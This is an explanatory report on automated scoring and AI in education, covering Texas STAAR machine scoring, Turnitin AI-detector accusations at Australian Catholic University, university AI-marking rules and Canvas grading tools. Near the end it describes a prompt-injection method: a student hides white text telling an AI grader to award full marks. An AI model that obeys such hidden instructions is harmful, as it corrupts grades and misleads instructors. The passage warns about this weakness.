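The teacher in Lowell could spot a serious error without any statistics because they had the essay, its score and some knowledge of the child who wrote it. This kind of check only works if teachers can see the essays and have time to read them.

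### Which answers Texas sends to a person

Texas relies less on random sampling to select answers for human scoring. In December 2023 it began using software from a company called Cambium to score written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a Texas Education Agency technical report on the reading and writing tests, describes three ways an answer reaches a human scorer. About 10% go at random. Others go because they look unusual, for example because they contain many words that were not in the software's training data. The rest go because the software gave its score a low confidence value, an estimate of how likely the score is to match a person's.

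The agency planned to send about 25% of answers to people. In spring 2024 it sent 28.2% of 9.69 million answers, partly because the software went through two versions during the season and a flag from either one was enough to send an answer to a person. The share for essays was 29.2%, made up of 9.0% chosen at random, 3.7% flagged as unusual and 16.5% flagged for low confidence.

When a person scores an answer, that score replaces the computer's. The scorers do not see the computer's score, which removes the risk of automation bias. Two people read each essay, and an expert settles any difference of more than one point. The agency received daily reports on how well human and computer scores agreed. The technical report still recommends getting human scores back faster so staff can update the software earlier.

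Selecting doubtful answers uses readers' time better than a purely random sample, because the software is most likely to be wrong on those answers. But this depends on the software giving its mistakes low confidence values. A technical fault may not lower the confidence value, which is a good reason to keep the random 10% as well.

Some essays get a zero without being read by a person, including those of eight words or fewer and those in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or the instructions. In grade 3, such rules gave zeros to about 16% of essays. Most of those zeros may well be right, and they follow from a fixed rule, like the automatic hold on a student's account. However, the random sample leaves these essays out, so it cannot be used to check whether the thresholds are fair to eight-year-olds.

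The technical report concludes that every question met the performance criteria on the random sample. Cambium supplied the software and also chose the thresholds for judging it, although the company used published standards and worked under the agency's direction.

### What rescoring changed

Texas districts can ask for a person to rescore a test, and they pay $50 only if the score stays the same. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune article republished by the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT, reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about 21% of the number requested.

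Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34% received higher scores. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives results from smaller batches. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, a district near San Antonio, submitted 597 tests and had 144 scores changed. Scores changed on 29% of the tests in grades 3 to 8 but only 8% of the high school English tests. Somerset submitted four tests, and three scores rose. Northside submitted 60, and three students moved up a level on Texas's four-level performance scale.

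These percentages don't measure the computer's error rate. Districts choose tests whose scores they expect to rise, so they should find more errors than a random sample would. KSAT reports that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests changed, but this understates the errors because nobody reread most of the other answers. Two competent readers can also differ by a point on the same essay, so if a state rereads only the essays just below a boundary, some scores will rise even if the first score was reasonable.

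The results also do not show that people score better than the computer. People had given 42% of the scores that were later raised, although they score only about a quarter of answers. The comparison is unfair to them because they get the answers that are difficult for the software to score, but it does show that a first reading by a person does not guarantee a correct score. Texas also makes scoring errors when the software is not involved. The Texas Tribune reported that nine campuses and five districts received higher ratings after experts, in an annual review, rescored short typed answers that the automated engine had not graded.

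Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, saw the rise in requests as a sign that teachers who read the essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed it to superintendents learning that they could ask for rescoring. The state had also begun to rescore some tests for free, which left districts with money to have others rescored.

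A point or two can decide whether a student graduates or has to do remedial work. Schools also receive ratings from A to F based partly on how many students reach each level, and the state can replace a district's elected school board after several years of poor ratings. Dallas estimated that rescoring, including the free kind, raised the ratings of five of its schools.

These stakes also influence whose essay gets a second reading. The North East district in San Antonio reviewed its students' scores and requested no second readings, because it expected no benefit to scores or school ratings. Northside used a model to find schools where requests might help. Districts have good financial reasons to do this, but a student whose essay was badly misjudged is less likely to get a human reading if her score is far from a boundary.

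In 2025–26, Texas introduced automatic rescoring for students one point below the next performance level, so their rescoring no longer depends on a district being willing to risk $50. Northside said automatic rescoring affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. Because the state covered those students, some districts submitted tests from students who were two points short instead. Students just above a boundary are not automatically rescored, so an error in their favour will usually stand.

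### Cost, speed and consistency

The Texas agency estimates that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The extra cost would be roughly $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in 2026. Machine scoring therefore saves a substantial amount, though districts pay for some of the checking. If the only scores that changed in 2026 were the 13,300 or so that rose, districts owed about $2.6 million for the rest of the checks they requested.

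Crocker-Roberge, who had reread the essays in Lowell, still thought that computer scoring could help schools plan improvements sooner. But some students wait longer for a correct score. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that rescored results arrived weeks after the school year ended. Meanwhile, some students believed they had failed and might need a remedial class.

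In 2019, DESE also cited consistency as a reason to use machine scoring. Software applies the same method to every essay, while a person may get tired or become stricter. This consistency is an advantage when the method works, and it makes errors easier to trace. But it also means that one fault can affect students in 145 districts at once, whereas a tired scorer affects only the essays she scores.

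Gibson (2024) reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that New Hampshire, another Cambium customer, had temporarily returned to human scoring for its elementary and middle school writing tests, for the first time in at least five years.

### The rules in 2026 and the tests planned for 2027

Massachusetts kept its 10% check in the latest version of its scoring rules, dated 26 September 2025, nine days after the Boston.com article. Crocker-Roberge had suggested that 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results. The arithmetic supports her if the aim is to protect each student, but comparing scores more quickly would probably help more than extra readings in detecting a statewide fault.

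The tests will change in spring 2027. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised MCAS Grades 3–8 ELA Tests*, students in grades 3 to 5 will write two answers of one or two paragraphs instead of an essay, and students in grades 6 to 8 will write one essay and one shorter answer. People score the new short answers during trials, and in October 2026 the department was still considering whether a computer could score them once they count.

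The department will still make students' individual essays available for the questions it releases, but not their individual short answers. Unless the state provides another way, teachers in grades 3 to 5 will therefore be unable to compare a child's writing with her score, which is how the Lowell teacher caught the fault.

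## AI-writing detectors at Australian Catholic University: a flag that held up results

Australian Catholic University (ACU) used a detector from Turnitin to estimate whether AI had written its students' essays. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added the detector in April 2023. It gives each piece of work a percentage. According to ACU's *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023), staff could see the percentage but students could not.

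A plagiarism report shows the source that a passage matches, so a lecturer can compare the two. An AI detector only highlights text that statistically resembles machine writing. With no source to compare, the student can do little to answer the flag except describe how she wrote the essay.

### From a score to "results withheld"

Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, described the case of Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. She was on a placement and applying for graduate jobs when Australian Catholic University (ACU) sent her an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern", which accused her of using AI on an assignment and asked for a written explanation. ACU took six months to clear her. While it investigated, her transcript was marked "results withheld". She believes this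 was partly why she did not get a graduate position, though the article does not give the employers' side.

ACU's *Student Academic Misconduct Procedures*, the version from 2023, set out the steps in such a case:

1. The lecturer in charge reads the work and any software report, and may ask the student for clarification. If there is enough evidence, the lecturer refers the case within five working days of learning of the problem.
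2. An academic integrity officer, who is a member of the academic staff, begins to investigate within five working days of receiving the case.
3. If the officer thinks the allegation has substance, a central team notifies the student and lets her see the relevant documents. She has ten working days to reply.
4. The officer decides within ten working days of her reply, or of the deadline if she does not reply.

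If the case was still open at the end of the study period, the team asked the results office to enter a grade of "Results Withheld".

The procedure therefore required two people to consider the evidence before the student received a formal notice. The ABC's documents suggest that this review was often minimal. A paramedic student told Bergin that the case against them relied on one report, which attributed 84% of their essay to AI. When the student asked for more evidence, ACU sent a copy of the essay without the highlighting. The student supplied dozens of pages of evidence, and ACU eventually dropped the accusation.

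### The disputed numbers

Internal documents seen by the ABC recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated", but the ABC's article gives no alternative total. She said ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not comment on how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

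These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 did not. ACU could then have confirmed at most about 600 breaches without AI and a similar number with it, unless some cases changed category. It dismissed another 1,500 referrals, which leaves more than half of the total unexplained. Many of these may have ended as "poor academic practice", a lesser finding that usually leads to advice instead of a penalty, or the total may be wrong, as Broadley said. Nobody can calculate the detector's error rate from these numbers, because the quarter that ACU dismissed included cases unrelated to AI.

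Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true, because even a case that should be dismissed immediately has to wait until someone opens the file, and ACU had told one student that it had many referrals and too few staff.

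### How advice became action

The detector could not withhold a result itself. In the University of St. Thomas's scheme, it would probably belong in the lowest tier, for AI that has no authority to act in any system. The student's record changed because of the rule on open cases, which depended only on whether the investigation had finished by the end of the study period. Nobody had to consider how strong the evidence was or how badly the student needed the result.

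The rule is older than AI detectors. ACU's 2014 *Procedures for Dealing with Alleged Breaches of Academic Honesty* barred the university from finalising a result until it had completed the investigation and the time for appeal had passed. This probably did less harm when a case began with a lecturer finding a copied passage. A detector can flag hundreds of essays in an afternoon, and any that a lecturer refers for investigation can end in a withheld result.

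The automatic hold for an unpaid balance is similar, but a balance is a fact that the finance office can check in a minute, and the student can remove the hold by paying. An allegation of AI use is an opinion about how she wrote something, and she can only wait for someone else to withdraw it.

The procedure's deadlines made the wait longer. Its four time limits add up to 30 working days, or six weeks, but the 2023 version did not limit how long an officer could investigate before notifying the student. Madeleine's case took more than four times those six weeks. ACU told another student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement. The officer could decide a case without a student who missed her deadline, but if the university was slow, her result stayed withheld. Students told the ABC that the notices arrived at the end of the semester, when the ten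 days for a reply could easily run past the end of the study period.

Withholding the result also shifted the burden of proof in practice. Officers were supposed to find evidence of misconduct, but the students Bergin interviewed said they had to prove their innocence. ACU's integrity officers asked some of them for notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had stopped. An honest student who wrote her essay in one sitting may have nothing to send. She also can't get her result until the university agrees to release it, so she has a strong reason to comply with any request or accept a small penalty. In Bergin's *Over a Dozen Universities Using AI to Catch AI in Cheating Cases* (2025), Beth, a former University of Melbourne student, said she had accepted a loss of four marks because she was too scared to keep contesting an allegation. The university would not comment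 on claims that it encouraged students to admit wrongdoing.

Louisiana State University (LSU) in the United States had a similar problem. WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026) describes a first-year student whose professor referred her in November 2025 after Turnitin rated her work 100% AI. In January she still had no credit for the course, so her record made her look like a part-time student, and she said she could lose two scholarships. LSU had received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds that autumn, and nearly half were still open in mid-January.

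A university has good reason to withhold a result, because if it releases a grade and later proves misconduct, it has to reverse the grade, and an employer may already have relied on it. The case is strongest for a student about to graduate into a job such as nursing, where a false qualification could endanger patients. But a delay also harms that student most. CQUniversity's *Academic misconduct understanding the process* calls withholding a grade a "standard administrative step" and says the university will process the grade as normal if there was no breach. Releasing the grade then does not restore a job or scholarship the student lost while waiting. A university could reduce the harm by hearing graduating students' cases first, or by releasing the result after a fixed period unless a named person gives a reason to keep holding it.

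The investigation itself can also be hard on students. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) reports on a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom had been under investigation for misconduct of any kind. Twenty-two is too few for a precise estimate, and students who were already anxious may have been more willing to answer. But evidence from people who have been through the process is rare.

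### What a 1% error rate means

If students submit 10,000 essays that they wrote themselves, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of such essays will flag 100 of them. The probability that a flagged essay was written by AI also depends on how many other students used AI and how many of them the detector catches. The table adds some AI-written essays to the 10,000 honest ones.

| AI-written essays added | Share the detector catches | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
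|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 100 | 71% |

The detector's false-positive rate is the same in every row, but the chance that a flagged student is innocent ranges from about one in nine to more than two in three. A lecturer who sees only the flag cannot tell which row applies.

The percentage on the report does not help her much either. According to ACU's 2024 guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, it is the proportion of the work that the tool attributes to AI. A score of 84% therefore does not mean an 84% chance that the student cheated. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, describes this confusion as one way a score quickly turns into an accusation.

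The risk also grows with every essay. If the errors are random, a student who submits 24 honest essays during her degree has a 21% chance of at least one wrong flag. But the errors are unlikely to be random. A student whose ordinary style resembles machine writing may receive several wrong flags, while most of her classmates receive none.

### How accurate detectors are now

Critics of AI detectors often cite a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues at Stanford. *Who Wrote This?* reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now edited the essays. But the paper cautions that these results may not apply to current tools.

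Newer tests of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, show much better results on purely human text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample and all 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. However, zero errors in 200 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, and the human texts were items such as news articles and research abstracts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on writing closer to student work, application essays from before ChatGPT's release. It found very low false-positive rates when it counted only essays labelled "AI". Both rates rose when it also counted those labelled "mixed", and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when it accepted low-confidence results as well.

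The results for mixed writing are worse. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used research abstracts from 2013–15, before ChatGPT existed, and neither detector flagged any of the originals. After light editing by AI, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are errors depends on the university's rules. ACU bans unauthorised paraphrasing and translation tools, so some of the flags would be correct there. At a university that allows AI to polish grammar, students who had done nothing wrong would be flagged.

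The paper also tested AI-written text that software had "humanized", or rewritten to avoid detection. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of these rewrites, as shown in the last row of the table above. A student who sets out to cheat can therefore evade the detector quite easily, while one who openly uses a grammar tool may not think to try.

None of these three studies gives a false-positive rate for Turnitin, the detector ACU used. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, reports that a study published in February 2026 tested Turnitin on 192 texts and found an overall accuracy of 61%. This secondhand figure counts both missed AI text and wrongly flagged human text as errors, but only the second kind leads to a false accusation.

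### What the ombudsman decided

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints against universities in England and Wales. In July 2025 it published six case summaries, all titled *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). It upheld two of the complaints, partly upheld one and rejected two. The other was settled.

One complaint the OIA upheld came from an autistic student who had received a zero. The detector had also flagged an earlier essay, but the university had accepted that the student wrote it without AI. The OIA was satisfied that the disciplinary panel had examined the essay itself and not relied only on the software. But the panel had compared it with the student's other work without sharing some of that evidence, and had not properly considered the student's plans and notes. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

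In the other, a Turnitin flag led to an oral examination, or viva, and the university failed the student for not understanding the work well enough. The OIA objected that the university had shared none of its evidence before the viva and had not asked how the student wrote the assignment. The student had also complained that the viva was held long after submission. A viva held months later may mostly test memory, which would weaken it as independent human evidence.

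The case the OIA partly upheld also involved a viva. The panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but according to the transcript, the student had said only that they used Google to find synonyms. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers, but let a separate finding of collusion stand.

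In the settled case, the essay contained references that did not exist, which is better evidence than a detector score because anyone can check whether a source exists. Still, the student had offered correct sources and earlier drafts, and the OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found them unpersuasive.

The OIA rejected two of the students' complaints. One student had admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it, and the OIA found that the university had considered a suitable range of evidence. The other had used a detector to argue that AI had written a marker's feedback. The OIA thought it reasonable for the university to give more weight to the marker's own account, because detectors "can be unreliable". It would be inconsistent for universities to then treat a detector's score as proof against a student.

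The OIA has not banned detector evidence, but its *Casework note* places the burden of proof on the university. The OIA expects the university to give students the detector's report, understand the software's limits and weigh the score against other evidence.

In January 2026, a New York court went further in *Newby v. Adelphi University*, annulling a misconduct finding against a student and ordering Adelphi to remove it from his record. The student sued after Turnitin's score of 100% for his essay led to the finding and he lost his internal appeal, according to *AI and plagiarism in higher education guidance for education institutions*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. Tan and Cheong's *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* reports that two other detectors had rated the essay entirely human.

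### One signal among several

Turnitin itself warns that its detector may misidentify human writing and should not be the sole basis for adverse action against a student. ACU's guidance took the same position, and some university policies bar findings based only on a detector. Universities usually apply this rule to the final verdict. But a student can lose a job because her result was withheld, and she would reasonably regard the withholding as adverse action too.

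The rule also depends on what counts as additional evidence. ACU's 2024 guidance suggested looking for fabricated references and quotations, which a reviewer can check. It also listed the absence of typing errors, which is just as typical of a careful student who uses a spellchecker. A lecturer who has already seen a score of 84% may also find an ordinary paragraph suspiciously bland. Additional evidence is more convincing if someone who has not seen the score notices it too.

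Writing teacher Anna Mills makes a practical case for keeping detectors. In *A brief update*, she says she combines detection with other strategies, looks closely at what students have shared about their writing process, and may ask to meet them before giving a grade. This can also delay a grade, but the teacher who has the doubt can settle it in one conversation. Mills noticed many more flags in autumn 2025 and wondered whether Turnitin had changed its algorithm. If it had, a university that tested the detector the year before could no longer rely on the results of that test.

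Without detectors, staff would still suspect students of using AI, and their hunches may be no fairer. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) says UK universities should stop using detectors as primary evidence until someone independent has validated them, and should rely more on staged submissions and oral defences. In reply to a reader, he accepted that these methods take more staff time per student, which is why universities under financial pressure turned to software.

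ACU turned its detector off on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, according to the university's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025). The ABC found that the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Lecturers could still refer students for suspected AI use based on other evidence, and students were complaining online about such accusations months later.

ACU's *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure* now gives the officer five working days to decide whether the evidence justifies going ahead. The university still withholds the result of any case that remains open at the end of the study period, and the procedure sets no deadline for releasing it.

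## Marking coursework with AI: what Melbourne allows and Sydney forbids

Each university can decide what part AI plays in marking its students' essays. Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker does not cover degree courses in England, and in Australia the rules differ between universities. Biranchi Poudyal, who researches AI governance at Charles Darwin University, contrasts two of them in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026). The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work. The University of Sydney bars the use of AI in marking summative assessment, which counts towards a final grade, but allows it in formative assessment, which gives students practice and feedback without counting.

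### One essay under two rules

The University of Melbourne has allowed staff to use generative AI in marking coursework since the first semester of 2024, according to its *GenAI for Assessment of Student Submissions*. Under its *Using AI for student assessment and feedback*, a lecturer first needs the endorsement of her faculty's associate dean for teaching and learning. She should use the university's secure internal tools. She must tell students which tools she will use and why, and let them opt out and have staff alone assess their work. She must also review whatever the AI produces, and she remains responsible for the mark. Using a generative AI tool alone to allocate marks is "not appropriate".

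The University of Sydney's *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?* forbids staff to derive or determine summative marks with AI "at any stage". Markers must also decide on the first version of the feedback themselves. Approved software may then correct their grammar, improve their wording or suggest further comments.

For formative work, however, Sydney lets approved AI generate marks, grades and feedback, which human markers must review "regularly". That seems to let them check only a sample. Melbourne requires staff to review AI output for any assessment or feedback, so its rule for formative work is stricter than Sydney's.

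| | University of Melbourne | University of Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that count | AI may assist; staff review its output | No AI at any stage |
| Feedback on work that counts | AI may assist; staff review its output | A person decides the first version; AI may polish it or add to it |
| Practice work | Same rule | AI may mark and comment; staff review regularly |
| Student's choice | Can opt out | Must consent before staff submit work to AI for feedback or formative marks |

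Suppose a lecturer thinks an essay deserves 58, and the AI suggests 64. At Melbourne, she can reread the essay, decide that she undervalued its use of evidence, and raise her mark to 61. At Sydney, giving it 61 would break the rule even if that is the fairer mark, because AI helped to produce that mark.

Melbourne's guidelines do not spell out what reviewing an AI's "outputs" involves. A lecturer who reads the AI's comments, finds them sensible and accepts the mark has literally reviewed the output, but she cannot know whether the comments fit the essay unless she has read it too. The guidelines make her responsible for the judgement, which implies that she should read the essay.

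### Why the universities differ

Melbourne expects AI to make feedback faster and to encourage more discussion between students and staff. Its examples of AI use include commenting on an essay's proposed structure, checking the quality of a student's code and expanding a marker's short notes. It does not allow AI to be the sole marker because students, parents and government can reasonably expect academics to assess students' work, and because careless use could damage the relationship between teacher and student.

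The specific risks listed in Melbourne's guidelines all concern intellectual property, such as a lecturer uploading a student's essay to an outside service. Secure internal tools deal with those risks well, but they don't stop the AI from giving a wrong mark. The university depends on the lecturer's review to catch those errors.

Sydney presents its ban as a pause while it learns how reliable AI marking is and whether people want it. It cites Australia's national AI ethics principles, which include transparency, privacy and human accountability, and it hopes to avoid distrust among staff and students. Student members of its working group stressed that staff should behave as they expect students to. A student who has to declare her use of AI can fairly expect her marker to do the same. Sydney also says its guidelines will change and may become redundant.

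Singapore Management University also bars AI from grading summative work, but its reasons have more to do with accuracy. According to *SMU's stand*, AI may miss nuance and originality, favour conventional answers or mark inconsistently, and summative grades affect students' progress and awards.

Distrust of AI marking seems to be widespread. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) reports that Instructure, which makes the teaching platform Canvas, surveyed 1,125 people and found that between 88% and 94% were sceptical of AI in high-stakes grading or academic decisions. Instructure sells AI grading tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate their scepticism.

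Sydney's rule is easier to explain than Melbourne's, but it also seems to exclude AI as a second marker. In Massachusetts, a person and a computer each score every grade 10 essay. A similar arrangement at a university could alert a tired lecturer who has given 48 to an essay worth 58. Melbourne's rule allows a lecturer to use AI this way by deciding on her own mark before she looks at the AI's. The university does not require that order, though, and marking first would save less time than starting from the AI's suggestion.

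### What agreement with human markers shows

Whether Sydney should end its pause depends partly on how well AI marks. Researchers usually test this by comparing its marks with those given by people. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?*, by Jukiewicz and Wyrwa, reviews 42 empirical studies of AI grading and feedback. A 2026 review by Crompton and Burke covers 72 studies. Poudyal cites it for the finding that educators use generative AI for grading and feedback, but that finding doesn't show how accurately the software marks.

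Poudyal also describes a study by Steiss and colleagues (2024) that compared human and ChatGPT comments on 200 secondary school essays. The human feedback was better on four of five dimensions, although the differences were fairly small. The study is useful evidence about feedback on school essays, but it used what is now an old version of ChatGPT and gives no rate of agreement on marks. Poudyal warns against applying it directly to university grading.

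A university that sees an agreement rate in a vendor's brochure should first ask how spread out the marks were. Suppose a lecturer rates 100 essays from 1 to 5 and gives 60 of them a 3, while a program gives all 100 a 3. They agree on 60% of the essays, although the program has not distinguished between any of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

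kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance agreement is also 60%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give 1.

Even a high kappa measures agreement across a batch of essays, not the reliability of any one student's mark. Suppose the AI and a lecturer each mark 200 essays on a 100-point scale and come within five marks of each other on 180. The agreement rate is 90%, but it doesn't identify the 20 students whose two marks are further apart. Smaller gaps can matter too. If the pass mark is 50 and the lecturer gives an essay 52 while the AI gives it 48, the pair counts as agreement, but the student passes with one marker and fails with the other.

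The AI's average mark can be exactly right even when individual marks are wrong. If it gives ten students eight marks too many and another ten eight too few, the errors cancel out.

Measuring the AI by its agreement with human markers also assumes that the human mark is correct. A lecturer and an AI may both overrate fluent prose and so agree on a mark that is too high. Singapore Management University's worry about originality is hard to test with agreement rates because very original essays are rare. If the AI badly undermarks the five most original essays out of 200, the agreement rate falls by at most 2.5 percentage points.

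The comparison is fair only if the lecturer marks without seeing the AI's suggestion, since seeing it can move her mark closer to the AI's. Texas hides the computer's score from its human scorers for this reason. The final marks from AI-assisted courses at Melbourne would not be a good test, because a lecturer may have seen the AI's mark before deciding on her own.

### When an update changes the tool

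A vendor might change a tool a month after a university has done all this testing and approved it. Poudyal imagines a university that approves an AI tool for drafting feedback. After an update, the tool also suggests a grade, gives reasons for it and can enter it in the university's marking system. The lecturer still has to confirm the grade but no longer has to work it out herself.

He argues that the university should have to approve the tool again. Feedback helps students learn, while a grade records what they have achieved and often decides whether they can continue, so permission for one should not cover the other. A vendor's evidence that the new version performs better does not show that its grades are a valid judgement of a student's learning.

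Poudyal would require a review after any of three changes:

- The tool moves from giving feedback to grading.
- Its role in misconduct decisions changes.
- Human intervention moves to a later point, after the first results have gone out.

The last of these is easy to overlook because a person remains involved. A lecturer who used to check marks before release might now check only those that students dispute. The university still formally has human review, but students who do not dispute their marks no longer get it.

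Under his proposal, technical and procurement staff would supply most of the evidence about what has changed, and students could point out possible harms. The academics responsible for assessment would decide whether the old approval still holds. He takes the idea partly from the EU's AI Act, which requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, except for certain changes the provider planned and documented in advance.

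Melbourne's guidelines let staff use tools already in the university's enterprise suite, such as Gradescope, without endorsement, but require it for new generative AI tools. The guidelines do not make clear which rule applies when a vendor adds generative marking to a product the university already uses.

The obvious objection to reviewing every update is the workload. A university with 20 AI teaching tools, each updated monthly, would face 240 reviews a year. McIntosh argues in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help* that committees already struggle to keep up. He describes a week in June 2026 when Anthropic released a model on the Tuesday and took it offline by the Friday, after the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to it. A committee that meets once a month could have missed the whole episode. Waiting for a review can also leave students with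 a worse version of the tool, and a university may be unable to keep the old version if the vendor runs the software on its own servers.

This objection is strong against reviewing every update but much weaker against Poudyal's three triggers, which would leave out most routine fixes. The University of Otago's *Procedures for the expedited approval process for academic proposals* gives routine, low-risk changes to papers and programmes a separate, faster route if they are unlikely to disadvantage students significantly. The same division would work for software updates, although Otago did not write it for AI.

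A change of model is harder to classify. If a vendor replaces the model behind a grading tool, the tool still grades and the lecturer still confirms the grades, so none of the three triggers clearly applies, even though the new model may mark more harshly. Poudyal's broader test is whether an update materially changes a tool's influence on assessment. That could cover a change of model, but only if someone notices the change.

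The university could keep 50 essays that staff have already marked without AI and run them through each new version. If the old version averaged half a mark above the staff and the new one averages three marks below, the academics have a specific change to discuss. At 20 minutes an essay, marking the set would take about 17 hours, and later tests would need little staff time. Fifty essays from one subject would not reveal every problem, but they should reveal a general shift like this one.

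### How Canvas holds back a suggested mark

Universities can build part of these rules into their software. In Canvas, which Melbourne uses, several settings and buttons control whether a student sees an AI-suggested mark.

Instructure released IgniteAI Grading Assistance to all Canvas customers on 18 April 2026. It is off by default, so instructors can use it only after an administrator enables it for the whole institution, part of it or single courses. Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* lists it as disabled for all courses as of June 2026. Instructors there cannot use it by mistake, but no Canvas setting can stop them from pasting an essay into a chatbot.

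Sydney's rule would be harder to enforce in this way. Instructure's release notice lists no setting for individual assignments, and one course may include both practice essays and essays that count towards the final mark. A university with Sydney's rule could switch the function off and lose a permitted use of AI, or leave it on and trust staff to use it only for practice work.

Where the function is on, the instructor opens an essay in SpeedGrader, the marking screen in Canvas, and clicks "Auto-Evaluate". According to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader?*, the software then fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion in the marking rubric. The instructor can change any of them and has to click "Submit Assessment" to complete the evaluation. Instructure tells instructors that they must review and approve everything before submitting. The essay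 appears on the same screen, which makes a proper review easy, but the guide describes no check that the instructor has read it.

The software does not verify factual claims, judge whether cited sources are credible, or check word counts and citation style, so the instructor has to. It considers only what the rubric states, so it may give no credit for an original argument if the rubric does not allow for one. Instructure also says that the software has only "limited defenses" against attempts to manipulate its grading instructions. A student could hide a sentence in tiny white type telling the AI to award full marks, and an instructor who reads only the ratings might never notice.

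Once the instructor submits the assessment in SpeedGrader, the mark automatically appears in the course gradebook, as MSU Denver's *Use SpeedGrader in Canvas* explains. If she has chosen manual posting, Canvas hides the marks from students until she releases them. With automatic posting, students see each mark as soon as she enters it, so "Submit Assessment" is the last approval step.

Manual posting is worth the extra click because it lets the instructor look at the whole class's results before any student sees them. She may notice that the AI has given nearly everyone the same rating or that one good student has failed. Boston College says some instructors prefer to release grades from the gradebook because it shows more clearly which grades students will see.

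Students then see a label saying the evaluation was "AI-Assisted". The label is accurate but comes too late to serve as the notice Melbourne requires, because students there must be able to opt out before staff use the AI.

Canvas also keeps a history of grade changes, with the date, the grader and the marks before and after. If someone changes a 58 to a 64 a week after release, the history shows whose account made the change. It is much less useful for checking what an instructor did with an AI suggestion. If the AI proposes 64 and the instructor lowers it to 58 before she submits, the history would normally show only the 58, because the 64 was never a grade. If she accepts the 64 without reading the essay, the entry looks the same as it would after a careful review.

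A university can calculate an override rate, the share of AI suggestions that reviewers change or reject, only if it keeps each original suggestion with the final mark. Instructure's guide to Grading Assistance does not specify whether Canvas does this. A university should ask before it switches the function on, because it may not be able to recover the suggestions later.

### What the Canvas agent may do

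Instructure also sells an agent for Canvas. The agent acts on a user's behalf through more than 500 of the platform's programming interfaces, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*. The company's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent availability for admins* says the agent can create assignments, manage extensions and send messages to students.

Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do* says that the agent won't modify grades in the gradebook and that this limit is intentional. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent guide* is less clear, because it says the agent helps users "manage" grades. That may only mean looking them up, since the announcement refers to tracking grades.

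For other actions, the user has to approve each step. In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, an employee who also teaches calculus says the agent always asks for approval before it completes an action. He has it find the students who scored below 70% on an assignment, create a remedial version for them and write them a message. The message goes out in his name, and the students have no obvious way to tell that an agent wrote it.

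None of these documents lists an action that the agent may take without confirmation. They do not say whether an institution can switch off the approval step, and the agent guide does not mention the step. A university that relies on the approval step should get it written into the contract.

Each approval is also about to cover more actions. In the demonstration, the agent built a module with an assignment for each of 11 lessons. It asked for approval to create the module, create each assignment and move each one into place, which makes 23 approvals if it asked every time. The presenter called this "a lot of babysitting" and said the company was working on letting users approve a whole plan at once. His complaint is reasonable, since someone who has clicked "approve" 20 times will probably not read the next request carefully. But approving a whole plan is useful only if the plan shows what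 will happen to each student. If the agent has put one wrong name on a list of 40, the teacher will catch it only if she can see the list and reads it.

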